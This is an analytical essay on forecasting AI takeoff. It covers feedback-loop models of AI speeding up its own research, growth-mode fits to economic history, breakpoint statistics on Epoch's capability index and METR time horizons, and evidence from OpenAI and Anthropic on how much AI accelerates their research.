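| 1 | 8.3 months | 15.6 months |
| 10 | 25 days | 7.1 months |
| 100 | 2.5 days | 6.1 months |

Making research a hundred times faster would make a lead double a hundred times faster if there were no delay, but only about 2.6 times faster with the delay. This is a serious problem for any forecast whose fastest phase comes from speeding up research without shortening the development cycle. However, R can still rise, and a very high R increases the gain from each cycle. The formula also describes small leads around an existing path, so it doesn't cap the overall speed of progress.

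### Four scenarios and a baseline

Burtsev puts present capability at 0, AGI at 0.5, ASI at 0.8, and the limit of the current research paradigm at 1. The AGI and ASI levels are illustrative, and the model includes no description of what an AI at 0.5 could do. He set the baseline to reach AGI in 2050 so that it would roughly match expert surveys.

All four scenarios with feedback have a six-month delay and a surviving share that rises from one half today towards 1 as AI improves. They differ only in the recursive gain a. The times are Burtsev's, in years from 2026. The values of R follow from his formula for these scenarios, R = aχ(1 − x)/2, where x is capability.

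| Scenario | a | R today | Capability at which R is above 1 | AGI | ASI | AGI to ASI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0 | 0 | Never | 24.00 | 96.00 | 72.00 |
| Smooth scaling | 0.5 | 0.13 | Never | 21.35 | 74.13 | 52.79 |
| Weakly self-amplifying | 3 | 0.75 | 0.11 to 0.30 | 12.90 | 24.73 | 11.83 |
| Transient takeoff | 6 | 1.5 | 0 to 0.67 | 8.40 | 11.08 | 2.69 |
| Rapid transition | 15 | 3.75 | 0 to 0.87 | 4.50 | 4.95 | 0.45 |

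R does not pass 1 at the AGI or ASI level in any of these scenarios. In the two fastest, it is above 1 from the start, with AI no more capable than today's. In the weakly self-amplifying scenario, the period with R above 1 ends well before AGI, yet ASI arrives 71 years earlier than it would without feedback. In the smooth scaling scenario, R never reaches 1, but feedback still brings ASI forward by 22 years.

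In the rapid transition, getting from AGI to ASI takes 0.45 years. This is shorter than the six-month delay, so all the AI help that contributes to progress in that period comes from systems below the AGI level, and reaching AGI has no effect on how soon ASI follows. A threshold model fitted to the same curve could easily place a change of rate at AGI, which would wrongly imply that AGI caused the acceleration.

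The dates deserve little weight. Burtsev acknowledges that nobody has direct empirical estimates of *a*, of how steeply research difficulty rises, or of how quickly the surviving share rises, and he chose values to produce different kinds of path. The baseline is also doubtful. Experts who expect AGI around 2050 have probably already allowed for some help from AI, and if so, adding feedback to their date counts that help twice.

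### How a self-amplifying period ends

In Burtsev's model, research gets harder without limit as capability approaches the edge of the paradigm, so R eventually falls below 1 for any finite gain, however large. Earlier progress remains, but new leads stop growing. A new architecture or theory could then move the edge outwards and push R above 1 again, so one takeoff might contain several self-amplifying periods, each beginning at a different level of capability.

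Genewein and colleagues expect something similar for a more general reason. Hyperbolic growth in a finite system typically meets frictions long before the singularity, and these bend the curve into an S. They don't know where the curve would bend for AI research, because its automation has only just begun. Several of the frictions they describe correspond to different parts of Burtsev's model.

| Friction | Part of the model it mainly affects | What could counter it |
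|---|---|---|
| Remaining research problems get harder | Hardening rate | AI that chooses better hypotheses and needs fewer experiments |
| No reliable way to evaluate systems beyond human level | Surviving share | AI that builds evaluations and assists human reviewers |
| Waiting for large experiments and new chips | Delay | Simulation, for some experiments |
| Growing need for money, power and chips | Speed of research | Revenue from AI, greater efficiency, more construction |

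The second row may matter most for a fast takeoff. A company that can't tell whether a new model is better than the old one can't safely use it to build the next, however quickly its AI researchers produce candidates. Genewein and colleagues think self-improvement could stall or degenerate for this reason, but they leave open how large each friction is, because more capable AI also strengthens the countermeasures.

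Hardware can also delay a capability without changing R. Burtsev illustrates this by assuming that ASI needs 100 times as much compute as AGI and that available compute grows by about 28% a year. A company with only twice the compute it needs when it reaches AGI would then wait almost 16 years for enough to run ASI, compared with 12 years in the weakly self-amplifying scenario without that limit. But Genewein and colleagues' figures for investment and hardware imply that the stock of compute has recently been growing much faster, nearly fourfold a year. At that pace the wait for hardware would be about three years, so software would delay ASI for longer than hardware would.

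### Several laboratories together

A forecast that follows one leading company can miss feedback that runs between companies. Suppose an improvement at either of two companies leads to 0.6 of a further improvement at the same company and 0.6 at the other. Alone, each company would have an R of 0.6, and its gains would shrink with each round. But if both improve by one unit, each receives 0.6 from its own work and 0.6 from its rival's, so together they have an R of 1.2.

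For any number of laboratories, Burtsev puts these effects in a matrix and takes its largest eigenvalue as the network's R. Davidson and colleagues use the same kind of calculation for software and chips.

Burtsev then compares three imaginary research environments:

| Environment | Research effort | Delay | First AGI | First ASI | AGI to ASI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed laboratories | 1.0 | 0.3 years | 10.40 | 16.53 | 6.13 |
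| Open ecosystem | 0.8 | 0.5 years | 9.75 | 12.58 | 2.82 |
| Global competition | 1.2 | 1.0 year | 8.97 | 13.42 | 4.45 |

The open ecosystem puts in the least effort but has the shortest gap between AGI and ASI, because its members learn so much from one another. This ranking depends on transfer rates that Burtsev made up. Companies that expect a decisive lead have a strong incentive to keep their best methods secret, which would reduce transfers when they matter most.

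### Whether capability is the wrong trigger

The best argument for Burtsev's position is that two companies with the same AI can have different values of R. Suppose a is 4 and σ is 3. A company that gets half of its AI's potential gains into the next model has an R of 0.67, and one that gets 80% of them into the next model has an R of 1.07. The first company could cross the boundary by improving its tests and review process, even if its AI became no more capable. Cunningham and colleagues draw a related distinction between research that AI could automate and research that it has automated, since slow adoption or regulation could keep people involved.

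However, Burtsev's scenarios don't fully support the argument. In each of them, the surviving share and the hardening rate depend only on capability, so R does too. The weakly self-amplifying scenario crosses the boundary at a capability of 0.11, so a modeller who knew its parameters could correctly set the threshold there. The scenarios show that the threshold can lie almost anywhere, which makes it hard to choose in advance. But a capability threshold would still work if AI's ability mostly determined how much of its research reached the next model.

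It might, because if people are the slowest part of the pipeline, automating their last tasks could raise the surviving share sharply. The milestones in recent forecasts also already describe the research system to some extent. The AI Futures Project defines its automated coder by its effect on a company's progress, and its condition for a taste-only singularity compares gains with hardening much as R does. Burtsev's objection is strongest against forecasts that attach a fixed speed to a level of ability and assume that every company reaching that level will progress at that speed.

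R also has a weakness, because it depends on the scale of measurement. In Jones's equation with an r of 0.9 and no delay, a small lead shrinks over time when measured by the logarithm of software efficiency, so R is below 1, but the same lead grows when measured by efficiency itself. Burtsev avoids the ambiguity by fixing a logarithmic scale and a set of tasks, but researchers who preferred another scale could agree with him about every event and still disagree about whether the system had become self-amplifying.

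## Looking for changes of growth rate in past data

If growth moves through phases, past data might show when the rate changed. Economic history is the longest record to search, and Robin Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998) effectively fits a threshold model to it.

### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson used 54 estimates of world output, from two million BC to the present. He treated output as a combination of several exponentials, each with its own doubling time. A new mode of growth starts as a tiny part of the economy, grows faster than the rest and eventually outweighs it. To combine an old mode x with a new mode y, he used

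output = (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a),

where the power a determines how abrupt the change is. If a is 1, the two modes simply add up. A larger a makes the switch sharper, and an a close to 0 makes it very slow.

| Mode | Doubling time | Starts to dominate | Increase in output due to the mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BC | 480-fold |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 190-fold |
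| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | More than 580-fold |

The switch to farming was fairly sharp, with an a of 2.4. The switch to industry was much less sharp, with an a of 0.094. Under the formula, the weight of industry's growth rate in the total takes more than 400 years to rise from 10% to 90%, so the world economy was still doubling only about every 15 years when Hanson wrote.

The economy grew about 250 times as fast under farming as under hunting, and about 140 times as fast under industry as under farming. Hanson calculated that if the next jump were of similar size, the economy would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. Most of his sample dates for this jump fell between 2067 and 2120, but two of them, 1976 and 1996, had already passed.

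He also fitted a simple sum of four exponentials, which described the past almost as well, with an average error of 1.8% instead of 1.7%. This version needs an extra mode that doubles every 58 years, and it puts the next mode's doubling time between 0.05 and 4 years. So two models that fit the same history about equally well give very different predictions for the next mode. In the abstract of a later version, Hanson wrote that the pattern only "weakly suggests" a new mode within the next century.

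### A single accelerating curve

Growth might instead have been speeding up all along, with no separate phases. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer proposed that population grows at a rate proportional to its size, because more people have more ideas. David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) builds on this work and on Hanson's. Roodman's growth equation is, more or less,

g = s × yᴮ,

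where g is the growth rate, y is population or world output, and s is a constant. This is the power law dA/dt = kAᵖ again, with p equal to B + 1, so any B above 0 leads to a singularity if the curve continues. Kremer's B is 1, so each doubling takes half as long as the last. In a comment on Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Roodman put B at about 0.55 for world output since 10,000 BC, which means that each doubling takes about 68% as long as the last.

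Hanson had compared his growth modes with a hyperbola, which missed the data by 10% on average and reached infinity in 2004. But each of his own fits had eight adjustable parameters, compared with two or three for a simple hyperbola.

A bigger problem for the single curve is that it no longer fits the data. Scott Alexander's *1960: The Year The Singularity Was Cancelled* (2019) plots the world economy's doubling time, which for most of history shrank along a nearly straight line that would have reached zero in the early 21st century. It stopped shrinking around 1960. Roodman points out that earlier slowdowns each ended with a burst of innovation, but accepts that nobody can be sure this one will.

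### Why the same history fits both

Hanson's growth modes follow almost the same path as Kremer's curve. Output grew 480-fold in the hunting era, then grew 250 times as fast under farming. It grew 190-fold in the farming era, then grew 140 times as fast under industry. The growth rate has therefore risen nearly in proportion to output, as Kremer proposed, but in two steps. To distinguish these steps from a continuous rise, we would need to know whether growth sped up within the farming era, long before industry.

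The evidence is weakest for that period. Economists estimate output before the last century or two mainly from population estimates, and Garfinkel argues that the premodern figures are too unreliable to establish a steady acceleration. If farming output doubled every 909 years, and estimates for two dates 500 years apart could each be wrong by 20%, the measured growth between them could imply anything from a doubling time of 440 years to a slight decline.

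Roodman replied that Garfinkel had mainly tested and rejected a B of 1, but that growth is faster than exponential for any B above 0. He is right, but a smaller B is harder to distinguish from 0 in poor data. Holden Karnofsky, in *A note on historical economic growth*, also thinks the historical record could reflect either continuous acceleration or separate growth modes.

### How researchers fit a break

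AI has a much shorter history, but its measurements are better. To look for a break in a series of test scores, researchers can compare a straight line with

score = a + bt + c × max(0, t − τ).

The slope is b before the date τ and b + c after it. A computer tries many values of τ, finds the best a, b and c for each, and keeps the date that gives the smallest sum of squared errors.

The bent line always fits at least as well as the straight one, because c can be zero. Statisticians therefore penalise it for its extra parameters. If n is the number of data points, k the number of parameters and RSS the sum of squared errors, the Akaike information criterion (AIC) is

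AIC = n × ln(RSS/n) + 2k,

and the model with the lower value wins. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) replaces 2k with k × ln n, which is a heavier penalty when there are more than seven data points.

### The 2024 break in Epoch's index

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. As *General capability* notes, the spacing of this scale depends on modelling assumptions. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* took the 17 models that set a new record between December 2021 and December 2025 and tried 5,000 possible dates when the growth rate might have changed.

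The best-fitting breakpoint was 8 April 2024. The index rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 after it, an increase of 85%, which Epoch rounds to 90%. AIC fell from 48.8 for the straight line to 43.6 for the bent one, and BIC from 50.4 to 47.0. The bent line cut the squared errors by about 42%. With 17 points, it needed a cut of 21% for a lower AIC and 28% for a lower BIC.

Epoch also refitted the lines to thousands of random resamples of the data. The bent line had the better AIC in 90% of the resamples and the better BIC in about 80%. The 90% intervals were wide, with the later slope between 1.3 and 3.1 times the earlier one and the break between March 2023 and August 2024.

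These tests probably overstate the evidence somewhat. The penalty counts the break date as one ordinary parameter, but the search tries 5,000 dates, and random variation could look like a break at any of them. The index had also barely risen in the year before the break, from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 127.3 for GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024. Almost any return to normal progress after such a lull would look like an acceleration.

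Epoch compared the bent line only with a straight one, not with a smooth curve. A parabola fitted to the bent line differs from it by 0.6 points on average over the four years, and by 1.4 points at most. The 17 record scores typically lie 2.8 points from the bent line. So the data clearly support some acceleration, but they can't show whether it was sudden. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, which introduced the method behind the index, also warns that real accelerations may be more continuous than a single break.

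### Reasoning models and the later trend

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) also fits smooth curves to four measures of capability, using eight kinds of curve, including a parabola, an exponential and a hyperbola. Epoch fitted each curve to the early data, checked how well it predicted the next six months, then added a data point and repeated the test. This penalises a flexible curve for following noise, because fitting noise doesn't help it predict later data.

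On three of the four measures, two separate lines predicted best, one for reasoning models and one for all others. Reasoning models produce many intermediate steps before they answer, and companies train them heavily with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its successes. Their line started higher and rose two to three times as fast as the other. Several accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so Epoch could not settle on a growth rate.

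The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. It gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and recent training has not focused on working under those limits. The other three measures concentrate on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers automatically. Progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that can't be checked this way. WeirdML also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it could easily miss a real acceleration.

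Epoch AI updated the index in September 2026 and found that reasoning models had gained 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. The separate trend lines for the two groups also explain why the original break seems to come before its likely cause. When OpenAI released the first reasoning models on 12 September 2024, the reasoning line was already 4.7 points above the other, or about nine months of progress at the old rate. The original bent line can't jump, so it has to bend early to fit this gap. The two new lines, extended backwards, cross in February 2024, seven months before that release, so a fitted break in April doesn't mean that anything changed that month.

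Since the jump, progress on the index has been steady. The record rose by 14.8 points a year from o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5 in August 2025, and by 14.9 points a year from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. If each capability gain were noticeably speeding up AI research, the second rate should be higher, unless something else was slowing progress.

### METR's time horizons

Growth in METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes 50% of the time, also seems to have sped up. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives different doubling times depending on which models the trend includes.

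| Models included | Old tasks | New tasks | Growth per year with new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

A smoothly accelerating curve would also produce shorter doubling times for later starting dates, so they don't establish a break. In a short series, the estimate also depends heavily on the starting point. With the new tasks, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 has a horizon of 3.5 minutes and the November version 3.6, so a trend that starts in 2024 leaves out a flat stretch.

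The choice of tasks also affects the measured growth rate. METR's expansion of its task set from 170 to 228, which kept most of the old tasks, shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 by a fifth. The time horizon estimates for the two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones and therefore measure a slightly different trend.

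Only 31 of the new suite's tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just 5 of them and estimated the rest. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 320 minutes therefore has a wide interval, from 170 to 729 minutes. In March 2026 METR corrected recent models' horizons downward by up to 20%. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, so the correction would lengthen the 89-day doubling time by a few days. The larger problem is that the tasks are now too easy to measure the best models. METR considers horizons above 16 hours unreliable, so its suite can't show whether the trend sped up again in 2026.

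### A possible second acceleration

In November 2026, data from Anthropic gave evidence of another change. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company let researchers see its scores for unreleased models. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

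Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other analysis choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that the tests might have understated the abilities of Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate its later speed-up, or that other companies might tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

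The apparent growth rate also depends on which models are included. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Claude Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. He thinks that reading is untenable once internal models are included. Internal models are better evidence about the newest systems, but including them can distort the trend. If older models are dated by their public release and the newest are dated earlier than theirs, recent progress will look faster than it was.

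Outsiders can't easily check any of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying that revealing what drives the speed-up could help other companies go faster too (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

### What caused the change in 2024

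Reasoning models are the best-supported explanation for the 2024 acceleration, because progress jumped when they appeared and sped up most in the skills they are trained on. But Epoch AI notes that, within a few months, companies used more reinforcement learning, trained models to reason step by step, and gave them more computing power to answer each question. Because these changes came so close together, the trend alone can't show which mattered most.

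If reinforcement learning was the main cause, part of the acceleration may be temporary. Suppose total training compute quadruples every year, and the share that goes to reinforcement learning rises from 1% to 50% in two years. Compute for reinforcement learning grows 28-fold a year during that time, but only fourfold a year once the share stops rising. According to Epoch AI's notes, reinforcement learning used about 10% as much compute as pretraining for OpenAI's o3, and between 10% and 100% as much for xAI's Grok 4. Much of the growth that came from raising the share may therefore have been over by mid-2025. But the index's growth didn't slow in the following year, so either the gains from reinforcement learning lasted longer than this simple account implies or something else replaced them.

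More compute in general is a weaker explanation. Steady growth in compute could produce steady progress, but progress would speed up only if compute grew faster than before or companies used it better. According to Infobae, METR was confident that faster growth in compute did not cause the later change at Anthropic.

AI's help with research is unlikely to have caused the 2024 change. In April 2024, the best public model in METR's original data, the November 2023 version of GPT-4, had a horizon of about eight and a half minutes. It is hard to see how systems that failed half the time on such short tasks could have nearly doubled the pace of AI research. By late 2025 the horizon was about five hours, so it is much more plausible that AI's help contributed to the later acceleration. METR attributes most of that acceleration to AI, but it bases this judgement on evidence about how the company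 works as well as on the curve.

### Why a break does not show feedback

As in Burtsev's model, extra people and chips can speed up progress without any feedback. If a company's effective research effort doubled, an index rising by 8 points a year would start to rise by 16, whether the doubling came from extra people and chips or from AI assistants. Feedback could make the slope keep rising, as better models provided still more help, but a growing budget could do that too.

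A straight line doesn't rule out feedback either. If AI makes researchers 50% more productive each year while the remaining problems become 50% harder, the two effects cancel. The index keeps rising steadily, but progress would slow down if the company stopped using AI. This could have happened on Epoch's index after 2024. Testing this requires comparing work done with and without AI, or at least measuring the other inputs.

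### Phases that have not started

A fitted break can give a useful growth rate for the phase after it only if that phase has begun. In the formula for the bent line, the term containing c is zero for every observation if τ is later than the last data point. Every value of c then fits equally well, and more data from before the break won't help to estimate it.

Hanson got around this by assuming that the next change would resemble earlier ones. Doing the same with Epoch's index would mean extrapolating from a single example. If the next break also multiplied the slope by 1.85, progress would rise from 15.5 to about 29 points a year, or to between 20 and 48 using Epoch's interval. But there is no particular reason to expect full automation of AI research to change the slope by the same factor as reasoning models did.

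Hanson's test on past data doesn't solve the problem. Using only data up to 1900, his three-mode model estimated an industrial doubling time of 6.4 years, close to the 6.3 he got with all the data. But industry had been growing for well over a century by 1900, so the test involved a phase that was already under way. Even so, the model estimated that industry would come to dominate in 2060 instead of 2020.

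Hanson's model does suggest that we could learn about a new phase early by finding it while it is still small. In 1750, world output took around a century to double, while the number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since then. Someone in 1800 who recognised science as the next mode of growth could have estimated its speed long before it affected the whole economy. But it is hard to know which process to choose because, as Hanson notes, almost all fast-growing parts of an economy slow down as they become large.

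## Measuring how much AI speeds up AI research

Past capability scores alone can't separate AI's help from other causes of faster progress. A threshold model needs measurements of today's progress multiplier (the factor by which AI speeds up research) and of how much that multiplier rises as AI becomes more capable. Today's multiplier sets the pace of the current growth phase, and its rise affects when the next phase begins and how fast progress is during that phase.

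Suppose AI now makes software research twice as fast, and the next threshold is five times as fast. If each point on Epoch's capabilities index raises the multiplier by 5%, the threshold is about 19 points away; if each point raises it by 15%, it is less than 7 points away. At the recent pace of about 15 points a year, AI would reach the threshold in fifteen months in the first case and five in the second.

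### Adding up the feedback loops

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues set out a way to calculate whether AI progress can sustain its own acceleration. It relies on elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity that a 1% change in another causes while everything else stays the same. In symbols, the elasticity of Y with respect to X is

ε(Y, X) = (∂Y/∂X) × (X/Y).

Let A be the efficiency of AI algorithms, C the capability of the AI, and dA/dt the rate at which researchers improve the algorithms. Better algorithms affect that rate directly, because earlier discoveries can make later ones harder or easier to find. They also affect it through capability, because better algorithms produce more capable AI, which helps with the research. Cunningham and colleagues multiply the elasticities along each path and add the results:

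total elasticity = ε(dA/dt, A) + ε(C, A) × ε(dA/dt, C).

If the total is above 1, a 1% improvement in the algorithms raises the rate of improvement by more than 1%. The percentage growth rate then rises even if the company adds no people or chips.

For example, suppose a 1% gain in efficiency directly raises the rate of improvement by 0.4%. The same gain also raises capability by 2%, and each 1% increase in capability raises the rate by 0.2%. The total is 0.4 + 2 × 0.2 = 0.8, so progress slows down. If AI became more useful to researchers and the 0.2 rose to 0.35, the total would be 1.1 and progress would accelerate.

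Only abilities that help improve algorithms matter for this calculation. Cunningham and colleagues think these narrow abilities could accelerate before broader ones do, because a computer can easily check whether a program runs faster. Faster progress on coding and mathematics benchmarks might therefore have little effect on the wider economy at first.

### How the calibration gets to 15%

To apply the condition to real data, Cunningham and colleagues combine human labour, AI labour and experiment compute into a single quantity, research effort. They also fold the direct path into the returns parameter r, which already reflects how quickly ideas become harder to find. The condition becomes

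r × (research effort gained per unit of capability) × (capability gained per unit of efficiency) > 1.

They set r at 1 because software efficiency and research effort had each roughly tripled every year. For the last factor they use 6.5, the slope of Epoch's index against the natural logarithm of training compute. This assumes that better software raises capability as much as an equal increase in compute does. As a rough check, tripling software efficiency would add about 7 points a year and growing compute four to five times a year another 9 to 10, for a total close to the 15.5 points a year that Epoch measured after the 2024 break in its index.

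The middle factor, which measures how much AI helps research, then has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means one point on the index has to raise research productivity by about 15%. Doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. With an r of 1, research effort has to double as well to keep progress going at the same pace, and it doubles over 4.5 points if each point adds roughly 15%.

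Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

To estimate the actual return, Cunningham and colleagues start with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 alongside its coding agent, Claude Code. They assume AI gave engineers no clear benefit at that time. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and engineers at Anthropic have reported that Claude makes them four times as productive. Since 4^(1/16) is 1.09, each point added about 9% to productivity. With the other two factors unchanged, the condition's left side is about 0.56, so the feedback would have to become 1.8 times stronger to sustain an acceleration.

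### How uncertain the 9% and the 15% are

The required return depends on r, and the software progress estimates in the earlier section on economic models give very different values for r.

| Software progress per year | r | Return needed per index point | Strength of feedback if the return is 9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.2 |
| 2.5 times | 0.83 | 0.18 | 0.5 |
| 3 times (used in the calibration) | 1.0 | 0.15 | 0.6 |
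| 4 times | 1.3 | 0.12 | 0.7 |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 0.07 | 1.2 |

With the highest estimate of r, a return of 9% would be enough, so the calibration's reassuring result depends on the choice of r as well as on the survey of engineers.

The 9% is probably too high as an average. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, and research also depends on experiments, which don't speed up as much as engineers do.

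But an average can hide a recent increase. Suppose AI doubled productivity over the first 12 points and doubled it again over the last 4. The average return is still 9%, but the return over the last 4 points is above the required level, at 17% to 19% depending on whether we compound it continuously or point by point.

There is some evidence that the return is rising. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's comparison of research decisions made by Claude and by human researchers. Claude models from 2025 made the better decision half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. This suggests that AI is improving at research taste as well as coding, although the comparison doesn't measure how much faster the research went.

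### What the companies report

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of building an automated research intern. OpenAI uses the term for AI that works under people's direction and can finish a clearly specified piece of research, even one that would keep an experienced researcher busy for a few days. People still set the priorities and judge the results.

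By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent time for every workday of human labour. As eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* explains, the ratio measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. It also counts running time, so a day an agent spends on a dead end adds as much as a day that leads to a discovery.

The figures on completed tasks are more informative. Over six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. An AI classifier judged success, and OpenAI left out cases where the outcome was uncertain. High-level planning made up a tiny share of what the agents wrote. Each researcher also ran more experiments, but OpenAI's computing power had grown considerably too, so AI may not explain the whole increase.

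Anthropic has reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's merged code in May 2026, and that its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. But Anthropic wrote in its August risk report that it did not believe AI had doubled the company's rate of progress. Both can be true because writing code is only part of research. If coding took a quarter of researchers' time and AI did it instantly, research would be only 1.33 times as fast.

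Both companies have reasons to favour particular answers. OpenAI set the research intern goal, defined it and decided when it had been met. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors may like to hear that its models improve themselves. But Anthropic would have to have stronger security and monitoring if it found that AI had doubled progress.

### Why productivity is not the progress multiplier

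More code doesn't speed up research by the same factor, because someone has to review the code and use it. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review had become Anthropic's new bottleneck. AI can also make it worth writing code that nobody would have bothered with before, such as a tool to display the results of one experiment. That code is probably less useful than the code engineers already had time to write.

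The same problem affects surveys about productivity. Suppose a researcher spends half the day coding and half on other work, and AI makes coding ten times as fast. The same work now takes 55% of the time, so the researcher is 1.8 times as productive. But if the researcher still codes for half of each day, each day's work would have taken 5.5 days without AI. Both 1.8 and 5.5 are reasonable answers to a question about productivity, but 1.8 is a better measure of AI's value if the extra code isn't worth much.

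METR (2026) raised other objections in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's February risk report. It thought Anthropic's staff survey provided little evidence because of the sample size, the wording and the coarse questions. Earlier METR research had also shown that people find it hard to answer such surveys accurately.

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that by the autumn, staff who used Anthropic's best internal model told METR they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. A few months earlier, staff had reported half that gain with Claude Mythos 5.

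Under the Cobb-Douglas function from the section on economic models, this twelvefold gain for staff produces a much smaller gain in research speed. If labour has a weight of one third, 12 times as much labour multiplies research effort by 2.3 when compute is fixed. If labour has a weight of 0.6, it multiplies effort by 4.4. Software provides about half of overall progress, so overall progress would be roughly 1.6 to 2.7 times as fast, before allowing for the easier ideas running out sooner.

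The doubling of self-reported productivity from 6 to 12 also doesn't show that the feedback has become self-sustaining. Even if labour were the only input to research, the newer model would have to be less than 4.5 index points better than Mythos 5 for the return to exceed the 15% level. The usual pace is 15 points a year. At twice that pace, Anthropic would gain 10 points in four months, and doubling productivity over 10 points is a return of about 7% a point, below the 15% level.

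### Measuring the speed-up from its results

Another approach is to measure how fast AI is improving and then work out how much of any speed-up comes from AI. Four METR researchers did this over 11 weeks for the assessment of Anthropic, introduced in the previous section. They had data on training and interviews with staff, as well as the scores for unreleased models.

Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes how METR considered the possible causes of the acceleration, which was about twofold, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR's researchers ruled out faster growth in training compute. They thought hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but couldn't explain why it lasted. Their best guess was that AI caused about 80% of it.

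This gives a rough progress multiplier. Suppose software had provided half of Anthropic's earlier progress and growing compute the other half. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling in the pace of overall progress, it makes software progress about 2.6 times as fast. Using METR's range instead of the central estimate gives 1.5 to 4.2. The true multiplier is probably somewhat higher, because AI already helped researchers somewhat in the earlier period. Even so, the central estimate is well below 5, the value Kokotajlo and Lifland assigned to a superhuman coder.

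In May, Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that it was too early to tell whether an acceleration had begun. Claude Mythos was a single data point, and an unusually large increase in training compute might have explained it. METR had access to Anthropic's internal data, so it could check that explanation.

However, outsiders have to trust METR's judgement about the 80%, because Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind it. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that some critics also doubt METR's ability to act as a check on Anthropic, because METR needs the company's cooperation. According to ETV Bharat, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but found it hard to say by how much. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis.

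Some sceptics think the speed-up depends on spending. *Iron Makes Iron*, by a writer who works at OpenAI, cites the objection that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing faster than its capabilities. METR's finding about training compute only partly answers this objection, because AIs that do research also need chips to run on. If Anthropic is getting more research done by running many more copies of its AI, progress could slow once it can no longer buy chips at the same pace.

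### When a doubling counts as a threshold

Anthropic's safety policy includes a capability threshold called "dramatically accelerated progress". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes its two conditions. First, Anthropic must observe or expect capabilities to improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. Second, the acceleration must plausibly be due to AI automating research, not to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

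METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had crossed the company's early warning threshold, although it agrees that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic wrote in a filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

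These judgements depend on which earlier period counts as the baseline and how long a faster rate must last to count as sustained. The estimates have also changed quickly. Mowshowitz notes that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 had put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more only six weeks before METR's assessment. A company could cross a threshold like this one several months before it has enough data to be confident that it has.

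### Whether the acceleration compounds

Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But feedback can double the pace of progress without being strong enough to keep accelerating it. Suppose the strength of the feedback is 0.5, so that each 1% improvement in software eventually leads to another 0.5%. That leads to a further 0.25%, and so on, for a total of 2%. If human labour and compute keep growing steadily, progress then settles at twice the pace it would have had without feedback. METR's finding of a twofold speed-up could reflect this process or the start of a much larger acceleration.

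METR did not find significant bottlenecks that would stop progress from accelerating further, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of those potential bottlenecks. So the public evidence for a twofold speed-up is stronger than the public evidence that the speed-up will keep growing.

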